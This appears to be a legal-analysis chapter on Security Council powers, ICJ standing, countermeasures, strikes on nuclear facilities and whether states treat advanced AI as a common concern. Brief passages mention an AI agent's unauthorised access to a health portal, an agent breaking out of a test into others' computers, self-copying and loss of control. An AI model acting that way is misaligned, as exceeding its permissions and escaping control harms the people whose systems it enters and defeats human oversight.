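For most of its history, the UN Security Council gave orders about particular crises. It first made general rules in 2001, when it told all states to take measures against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September. It made a second set in April 2004 with *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Under Resolution 1540, no state may support a non-state actor that tries to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also pass and enforce laws against these activities, and must control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing its borders and exports.

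Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this covers ordinary companies acting without their government's permission, as well as terrorists. The definition excludes a government's own weapons programme and any company working on it with official approval. Paragraph 5 adds that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and obligations of parties to the main weapons treaties. A nuclear-armed state can therefore comply fully with the resolution while continuing to build warheads.

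India, which had no seat on the Council at the time, objected to the method, saying that the Council was starting to "assume new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". Because the Council would both define the rules and supervise compliance, India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Some other governments would have preferred a treaty, which they could all have helped negotiate.

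Supporters replied that a treaty could take years and that the danger was urgent. They could also point to Article 41 of the Charter, which does not say that measures must concern a single crisis. The sponsors had held an unusual open meeting at which more than thirty states outside the Council commented on the draft, and the Council then adopted it unanimously. None of this fully answers India's objection, because commenting on a draft is much less than having a vote on it, and the United States and Britain had worked out the first versions between themselves.

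States have nevertheless mostly accepted the resolution, and in 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the committee that monitors it for another ten years. States probably accepted it more easily because no government wanted to defend terrorists' access to weapons such as nerve gas. A general resolution that stopped governments' own research would meet far more resistance.

Pakistan raised a different worry in 2004, that a resolution under Chapter VII might become an excuse for using force against a state that failed to comply. Britain answered that the text did not authorise enforcement and that any enforcement would need a new decision by the Council.

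### Orders to Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Council has gone much further against individual states. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* noted reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for nuclear weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, to declare their locations within fifteen days, and to admit inspectors urgently. Iraq also had to promise not to develop nuclear weapons or research and development facilities for them. Iraq accepted these terms within days, as a condition of a formal ceasefire. Its consent was hardly free, because its army had just lost a war.

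After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The order bound North Korea even though it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a state cannot withdraw from a Council decision as it can from a treaty. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) lists the sanctions in Resolution 1718, which cut off nuclear technology, large-scale weapons and luxury goods and allowed cargo inspections. North Korea rejected the resolution and has tested five more devices since.

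The Security Council's December 2006 order to Iran is the most relevant to the development of a technology. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it was enriching uranium, which it called a peaceful activity within its rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council had demanded in July that it stop. When Iran did not, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which required it to suspend all enrichment work, including research and development. The resolution also blocked trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze assets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006).

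The Council can therefore forbid a state to research something that a treaty entitles it to research. Whatever rights Iran had under Article IV, Article 103 of the Charter gave the Council's order priority. This is the strongest legal power anyone has over a state's development of a technology, but Iran kept enriching uranium despite the binding order.

Each of these states had also done something specific that the Council could object to. Iraq had invaded a neighbour, North Korea had tested a bomb, and Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years. The Council has never ordered a state to stop developing a technology just because the technology is dangerous to everyone.

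### The veto

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, including sanctions on itself. Article 27 requires a member that is a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. Any one of the five permanent members can also block an amendment removing the veto, because Article 108 requires all of them to ratify a change to the Charter before it takes effect.

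All UN members consented to the Security Council's powers when they accepted the Charter, but the five permanent members can veto any binding limits on themselves. They are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and the Council has never limited any of their programmes. The position would be similar for advanced AI, since the two leading developers, the United States and China, both have a veto.

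Permanent members of the Security Council can also protect other states. RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, explained that China and Russia would not have supported military force against North Korea, so Resolution 1718 expressly relied on Article 41, which covers only measures short of armed force. Their support weakened further as relations with the West worsened. In May 2022 both vetoed new sanctions after North Korean missile launches, although the other thirteen Council members voted for them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on violations of the existing sanctions. Those sanctions remain binding, but the Council lost its independent monitor.

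Israel has been protected less openly. In 1981 the Council called upon it to place its nuclear facilities under international safeguards, using weaker language than "decides", and Israel has not done so. The Council has never followed up with sanctions, which the United States would almost certainly have vetoed.

A veto can also stop the Council from taking up a common danger. In December 2021 twelve members supported a draft resolution that would have made the effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Russia vetoed it. India, then an elected member, also voted against it, partly because it thought the subject belonged in the climate negotiations, where every state takes part.

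When Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme in 2015, the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions in a way that prevented any permanent member from vetoing their return. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions over the others' objections. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Iran, Russia and China deny that this was valid. The procedure worked only because all five permanent members had approved it ten years earlier, but it might suit another agreement in which they fear each other's cheating more than they value their power to block action.

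### Taking the state to court

If the Council does nothing, other states can try the courts, but they must show standing, meaning that the law allows them to bring the complaint. This used to be difficult for a state that had suffered no injury of its own. In 1966 Ethiopia and Liberia lost a case against South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, because the International Court of Justice found that they had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case.

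Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of large-scale torture, was living in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could bring the claim simply because it was a party to the Convention against Torture. All the parties had a common interest in compliance, so each could demand that a breach stop. Senegal lost, and a special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

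*The Gambia v. Myanmar* extended this to a state with even less connection to the events. The Gambia, in West Africa, accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya minority. Myanmar objected that the events specially affected Bangladesh, where most of the refugees had fled. In 2022 the Court rejected the objection and held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another for breach of its main duties.

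Both cases rested on treaties. The 2025 opinion on climate change applied the idea to customary obligations owed erga omnes (paragraph 442). Jahn and Suchantke point out that the Court based their erga omnes status on a common interest, while earlier reasoning had relied on near-universal treaties or on jus cogens. This helps anyone complaining about a dangerous technology, since a duty to supervise laboratories is very unlikely to be jus cogens. However, the Court was discussing environmental commons, and a government could argue that an accident that spread through computer networks would damage many separate countries without damaging anything they hold in common.

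A state that has suffered no injury can also claim less. According to paragraph 443, it cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can ask for the breach to stop, for guarantees against repetition, and for reparation to those who were harmed. For a technology that has not yet caused a disaster, an order to stop the breach would be the most useful of these anyway. The Court said in paragraph 447 that stopping may mean revoking laws and administrative decisions, so a government that had licensed a reckless project might have to withdraw the licence.

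But a state with standing can't bring a case unless the Court also has jurisdiction, which depends on the consent of the state being sued. Belgium and The Gambia could rely on clauses in the two conventions that send disputes to the Court. Portugal had no such clause when it sued Australia in the 1990s over a treaty with Indonesia about the sea near East Timor. The judges agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to everyone, but said that this and consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". They refused to decide the claim because doing so would have meant ruling on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

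Of the permanent members, only Britain now accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. France ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests, and the United States ended its own while Nicaragua's case was in progress. In 2017, after the Marshall Islands had sued it, Britain excluded claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also consented. Discouragingly, all three governments had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general but withdrew or narrowed that acceptance after being sued over their weapons or security.

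Other states could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which doesn't require the consent of the state they are worried about. The opinion would clarify the law and embarrass a government that ignored it, but it wouldn't bind anyone. Even a binding judgment needs enforcement. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins its case may turn to the Security Council, but the other state may have a veto there. Nicaragua tried this in 1986 after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution calling for compliance.

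### Countermeasures by states that are not directly injured

States can apply pressure without going to court. They can refuse to sell a government advanced chips, deny visas to its scientists, or withdraw an ambassador. If no treaty forbids these steps, they are unfriendly but lawful, and any state may take them for any reason.

A countermeasure goes further, because it would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. Common examples are freezing a foreign central bank's money and suspending an air traffic treaty. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force or breach fundamental human rights. The state taking it must normally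 first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, and it must end the countermeasure once the breach ends.

These rules clearly allow an injured state to take countermeasures. If a country's lack of care led to an accident that poisoned its neighbour's rivers, the neighbour could use them against that country. It is much less certain whether a state that was not injured could do so on everyone's behalf. Article 48 lets such a state demand compliance with a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Article 54 leaves intact any right it has to take "lawful measures", but does not specify whether these include countermeasures.

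The Commission deliberately left Article 54 vague. James Crawford, who led its work on the articles, had proposed an explicit right for states that were not directly injured. Many governments objected in 2000, and some feared that powerful states would appoint themselves as police. The Commission adopted Article 54 instead and left the question to later practice. It found existing practice sparse and limited to a few states, mostly Western. Its examples included the suspension of air services with Poland and the Soviet Union after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, and the freezing of Yugoslav assets over Kosovo in 1998.

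Martin Dawidowicz collected many later cases in a 2017 book, *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law*, and concluded that practice now supports the right. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many states it had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. But governments often avoid calling such actions countermeasures, which makes the actions poor evidence of what they believe the law allows. One can also explain the measures against Russia as help requested by Ukraine, the injured state. The question remains open, though the trend seems to favour such a right in response to serious and obvious breaches.

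Even if the right to take countermeasures exists, it would be hard to use over a dangerous technology. A state that takes countermeasures risks a court later finding that the other state had broken no obligation, which would make the countermeasures themselves a breach of law. That risk is small after an invasion but large when the alleged breach is a failure of due diligence in supervising a laboratory, because outsiders can rarely see inside one. Cautious governments would probably keep to export bans and other steps that are lawful in any case.

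### Bombing a reactor: Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed to have acted in self-defence. It said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and considered itself at war with Israel, and that bombing the reactor after it had started up would have spread radiation.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. They often quote the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from an unfinished reactor is not immediate enough to meet that standard.

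Twelve days later all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. *Resolution 487 (1981)* called it a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that inspectors had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. The Council recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. However, it imposed no sanctions and did not order Israel to pay anything.

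The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her vote by saying that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether the United States would have condemned an attack that came after diplomacy had failed. The resolution's text contains no such qualification.

Defenders of the raid point out that by 1991 the Council itself was citing reports that Iraq had sought materials for a nuclear weapon. Israel's suspicions therefore look much more credible than the clean record of 1981. But Iraq also expanded its secret weapons work after the raid, and inspectors acting under Resolution 687 later dismantled the programme. The case shows that safeguards can miss a good deal, but it is poor evidence that bombing works better. Nor do later discoveries change the law that applied at the time of the raid.

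Israel bombed another suspected reactor, in Syria, in 2007, and hardly any government protested. This silence is weak evidence that the law had softened, because Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018 and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other states had no legal claim before them to accept or reject.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

On 13 June 2025, one day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leadership. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

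Israel offered two main justifications. The first was that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in April and October 2024 and supplied weapons to groups fighting it. If so, the strikes were part of an existing war and needed no new attack to justify them. The second was that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon and this was the last opportunity to prevent one. Inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and Iranian leaders had often called for Israel's disappearance. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning in defence of Israel.

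Critics, including many international lawyers, answered that Iran had no nuclear weapon and that nobody had shown it had decided to build one, let alone use it. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The exchanges of 2024 had stopped months before, so the critics saw no continuing attack to repel. They also argued that force was not the only means left, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June.

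The critics are more persuasive about the last-opportunity argument, which replaces an imminent attack with an imminent capability. Many states have rivals whose growing capability frightens them. The same reasoning would have allowed India to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant, and would allow China to bomb an American data centre. The argument about an existing conflict is more serious, and lawyers who agree on the law can disagree about it because they interpret the events of 2024 differently. But it depends entirely on the history between Israel and Iran, so it would not help a state that had never fought the country whose laboratory it feared.

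The Council had condemned the raid on Osirak but did not condemn these strikes. Little can be inferred from this, since the United States had taken part in the strikes and could veto any resolution. Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement was a reason for the Council to act, as it had in 2006.

### Whether a common interest has ever justified force by itself

States have never accepted a common interest alone as a legal ground for one of them to use force. In the preamble to the UN Charter, the founding governments resolved to ensure, "by the acceptance of principles and the institution of methods ...". The articles set out those principles and methods. They forbid force, leave states the right to defend themselves, and give the Security Council the power to authorise anything more. The Council therefore decides when the common interest requires force, and the methods exist to prevent a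 single state from deciding this for everyone.

Even governments that went to war without clear authority have mostly avoided such a claim. In 2003 the United States and Britain said they were invading Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, which they called a threat to the world. Their legal case was that Iraq's breaches of Resolution 687 had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, but it still relied on what the Council had decided. In 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said his country was defending others as well as itself, but Israel's legal argument was still self-defence.

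NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, over the treatment of Albanians in Kosovo, came closest to an exception. The Council had not authorised it and no NATO member was defending itself. Belgium and Britain argued that states may use force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but most of their allies avoided claiming a general right. The following year the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, declared that a right of humanitarian intervention had no basis in law. In 2005 all members of the United Nations agreed that they had a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, but they provided for force only through the Council.

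In 2004, a panel of former statesmen and diplomats advising the Secretary-General thought that a state with good evidence of a real but not yet imminent danger should take it to the Security Council. The panel had nuclear weapons particularly in mind. If the Council refused to act, the state would have to go on persuading, negotiating and deterring. The panel rejected unilateral preventive force because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". This is hard advice for a government that expects a catastrophe and faces a veto, but nobody has proposed a rule that would allow such force only to governments whose fears are correct.

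Such a government might finally plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and the breach does not seriously damage an essential interest of others. In March 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began to leak oil. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining cargo, and nobody protested. The Commission cites this as conduct that necessity could excuse. But a state that bombed a working laboratory in another country could not rely on this example, because the Torrey Canyon's crew had left, its owner had given up the wreck, and the bombs fell on no state's territory. The Commission also excluded any breach of a jus cogens norm from the plea, and gave the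 ban on aggression as an example of such a norm.

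## Whether states treat advanced AI as a common concern

Most ways of pressuring an unwilling state depend on it having broken a rule, and no obvious rule of general international law forbids states from developing advanced AI. One can check this with the test the International Court of Justice applied to nuclear weapons in 1996, which looks at what states do and whether they believe the law requires it. The same evidence shows whether states have begun to treat AI as a common concern of humankind, which would be a smaller step than a ban.

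### The texts governments have agreed on

Governments have adopted several texts on AI since 2024, but none of them limits how capable a system anyone may build.

| Text | How states adopted it | Does it bind states? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | By consensus | No | Asks states to stop certain uses |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | By consensus | No | Nothing; promotes access and training |
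| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Without a vote | No | Nothing; promises a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Without a vote | No; it sets up UN bodies | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | As a treaty, with 21 signatories by June 2026 | Only its parties, once in force | Mainly use; most research falls outside it |

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the resolution and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. 王 (2026), in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, reports that it covers the design and development of AI systems as well as their use. The Assembly said that states must respect human rights throughout a system's life. But it called on states to refrain only from using systems that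 pose undue risks to human rights or that nobody can operate lawfully. A company could train one without going against that call, as long as it did not use the system.

This consensus avoids the defect that the Court found in the resolutions on nuclear weapons, which many states had opposed. However, a unanimous resolution is evidence only of the views it expresses, and states did not vote here on whether to hold back AI development. China's resolution of July 2024 is even weaker evidence of their views on that question. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) describes it as a call, supported by 140 states, to give developing countries more access to AI.

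World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The compact is a series of political pledges ("we will"), like Nicaragua's 1979 promise of elections, and includes one to promote human oversight of AI. Shortly before the adoption, Russia proposed adding that the United Nations may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly refused to consider the amendment, by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions. The amendment concerned the whole pact, and Article 2(7) of the Charter applies whether or not a resolution repeats it, so the vote was not a decision that AI is a common concern.

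In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the two bodies promised in the compact, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Forty experts sit on the panel in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "non-prescriptive", and governments discuss it at an annual meeting of up to two days. The strongest verb in the text, "requires", applies to candidates for the panel, who have to disclose their conflicts of interest. No paragraph requires a state to supervise or close a laboratory. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, which was probably easier because it imposes so few obligations.

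The Assembly also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. The earlier resolutions and the compact have the same limit, so governments have kept military AI out of these common discussions from the start.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

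Signing a treaty does not make a state a party, though a state that has signed should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified in May 2026, but its ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date for the convention's entry into force for the EU, so the EU was not yet bound by it.

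Once in force, the convention will require its parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, they will also have to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though they need not impose one. This duty again concerns uses of AI.

Article 3 leaves most AI development outside the convention. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This testing exception might cover an agent that breaks out of a test and enters someone else's computers, but it would be much harder to apply to a laboratory quietly training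 a dangerous system.

Each party may either apply the convention's main obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second, looser option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Since companies build most of the leading systems, this flexibility weakens the convention where a limit on development would matter most.

### What governments said in September 2026

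Governments discussed AI much more in September 2026 than in earlier years, and with more alarm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and inequality.

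The danger under discussion had also changed. In a Security Council debate a year earlier, speakers warned that the misuse of AI or its use as a weapon could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control over them. A rule against misuse would not prevent a loss of control, so this change brings the discussion closer to the development of AI itself.

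Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, went further and called for licensing of the most advanced systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The Council took no decision, and RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no international agreement or shared limit on the pace of development.

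**The United States** rejected any such limit. The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that he would not accept a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf, and added, "You should do the same for your people" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). These remarks come very close to the old claim of domestic jurisdiction, though Kratsios also supported international dialogue.

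Later that month Trump said that the United States would not be putting on brakes. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is also not a treaty, because a government made it with companies. If a company ignored the promised precautions, the accord could still count against the American government under the duty to prevent harm.

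China asked for more regulation and for cooperation across borders. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). As the country in second place, China has an obvious interest in making this accusation. It had launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with 29 signatory countries by Mills' count. China has accepted the principle of international control more readily than the United States, but has not offered to stop its own companies at any particular point.

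**The European Union** has done more than either to bind itself. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act rests on the EU's authority over its own market and does not cover military AI. Among other European governments, Britain has made the most ambitious proposal. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards for safe development.

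Developing countries have mostly asked for a share in the technology and in decisions about it. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 states, most in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. A limit that froze the current distribution of the technology would have little appeal for these countries.

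Governments that want controls on advanced AI have generally asked for new standards, and have not argued that international law already forbids anyone to build it. Opponents of nuclear weapons claimed from 1961 onwards that using them was illegal, but the International Court of Justice found too little opinio juris to establish a ban. A court considering advanced AI would have hardly any claims of illegality to weigh.

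### From October to early December 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on what Trump now calls "superintelligence". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the dialogue's purposes. Each side will have a direct channel for promptly warning the other of serious AI incidents, and they expect to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The channel is some evidence that both governments accept that AI work in one country can be the other's legitimate business, since there would be no reason to promise a warning about an accident that concerned only the country where it happened. It is a weak basis for a duty to all other states, because two states can agree to warn each other about anything.

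On 19 November Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi also spoke of keeping AI under human control. This is the closest the two leading developers have come to a shared limit, and it applies to how AI is used. It is doubtful that they meant it as a legal commitment, since the public knows of it mainly from a television interview.

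Two days later, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports campaigners' complaint that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language although most countries favoured work towards a treaty. Governments have discussed these weapons, which would choose whom to kill, for well over a decade. If they can't agree to begin negotiating on them, they are unlikely to agree quickly on rules for advanced AI, which is used mostly for office work.

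In the clearest recorded vote, on 24 November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the scientific panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

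A vote this divided is poor evidence of opinio juris by the standard the Court applied in 1996. But the governments that voted no were objecting to the draft's process and content, not defending a right to build dangerous systems. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions had begun, and the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue.

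The 79 states that supported the draft wanted more countries to have AI, so they were not voting for restraint either. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) lists the draft's main points, which include opposition to a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, wider access for developing nations, and the exclusion of military AI. Both sides could have voted as they did whether or not they agreed about catastrophic risk, so the vote provides almost no evidence of their views on it.

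### What governments do

The United States and China are openly helping their companies build advanced AI, so there is no restraint for a court to interpret. Governments that believed they were free to continue would be expected to act this way.

Some companies have promised restraint. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Such promises by companies are not state practice, and even a pause ordered by a government would not help create custom if the government acted out of fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

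Governments supervise AI to some extent. Kratsios told the Council that the United States had worked with leading laboratories on testing new capabilities. This looks like a first step toward the care that the duty to prevent harm requires, although he presented it as American policy, not as an obligation to other countries. The United States also intends to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which limits development quite directly. But this is hardly evidence of a general rule against development, since the United States wants its own companies to develop AI faster.

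The United States' objections so far would probably not make it a persistent objector, exempt from any custom that later forms. It has objected often and in public, but to global governance in general. A persistent objector has to object to a particular rule, and no such rule exists yet. In 2024 the United States also led a resolution that asked all states to stop using certain systems. The present government's statements would count for more as an objection if it or its successors repeated them after other states had proposed a definite limit.

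### Calls from outside governments

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, called on states to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Some of their examples concern how AI is used, such as letting it command nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission, and a ban of that kind would extend to development. In July 2026 employees of AI companies also put public pressure on governments with a letter. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a set of red lines.

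These appeals are not state practice, however many people sign them, because a Nobel laureate or an OpenAI engineer cannot accept an obligation on behalf of a country. The International Law Commission said in 2018 that the conduct of other actors does not itself create custom, though it may be relevant when assessing state practice. The Court received well over a million signatures against nuclear weapons before its 1996 opinion, but did not rely on them in its reasoning on custom. Altman's and Amodei's testimony is not state practice either, because speaking in the Council's chamber did not make them representatives of the United States.

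But the appeals may still have a legal effect through the duty of due diligence, which does not allow a government to ignore plausible warnings. Such warnings now come from employees who work on the systems and from executives who have commercial reasons to play down the danger.

### The case against the status

Not everyone accepts that advanced AI threatens all of humanity. Bengio told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", while Trump has ridiculed predictions that AI could kill everyone. Researchers also disagree, and none of them can measure the risk of losing control as scientists could already measure carbon dioxide in 1988. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about how strict a limit should be, but a weaker reason to refuse AI the status of a common concern, which states gave to climate change before the science was settled.

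The expected benefits of AI are a more serious objection. Many governments hope that AI will improve medicine and education and help their economies grow, and poorer countries may need these things most. States recognised climate change as a common concern even though coal had also brought great benefits. But it could be much harder to give up the danger of AI and keep the benefit. Other sources can supply the same electricity as coal, whereas a system that is good at designing medicines may, for that reason, also be good at designing a pathogen.

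The fact that AI is mostly a civilian technology should not count heavily against treating it as a common concern, since climate change is a common concern and its sources include power stations and farms. Part of the difficulty comes from proposing "AI" as the common concern, which is like proposing coal instead of climate change. A careful proposal would name something like the loss of human control over advanced AI, or its use to make biological weapons. A hospital's diagnostic software would then not concern other states, and a government could accept the proposal without regarding AI itself as bad.

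Some states may also suspect that those who invoke humanity's interest are concealing a wish to stay ahead, as Fu suggested of the major powers. The suspicion is reasonable, and the best reply is probably to give these states a share in the assessment and in the benefits. But it bears more on the terms of a limit than on whether everyone shares the danger.

### AI and the features of accepted common concerns

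Defined this narrowly, the danger has most of the features of accepted common concerns. Its causes lie within national territory, in the laboratories and data centres of a few countries. If a system escaped control, or someone used it to design an epidemic, the harm could reach states that had no part in building it. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China, the EU and more than two dozen other governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and described many of AI's risks as inherently international.

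It is less obvious that no state can prevent the harm from advanced AI by acting alone. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a handful can build the most advanced AI. The United States could remove a large part of the immediate risk by restraining its own companies, but not all of it, because China would continue and others would follow. Together, the two countries might come close to preventing the harm today. As more countries learn to build such systems, it will become clearer that no state can prevent the harm alone, but a limit will also become harder to negotiate.

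If Amodei and Bengio are right about the worst cases, the harm from advanced AI clearly threatens something on which human life depends. The incidents so far, such as an OpenAI agent's unauthorised visit to an Australian health portal, have been far less serious. A credible forecast is probably enough to establish this feature, as it was for the climate, but a sceptical government could dispute the forecast in good faith.

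States have not recognized advanced AI as a common concern. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, but fewer than thirty countries signed it and it does not use the term. The General Assembly has given AI a scientific panel, but without the recognition that accompanied the climate panel in 1988. Speeches by 128 delegations show that most governments consider AI important, but not that they agree on what, if anything, they owe each other about it.

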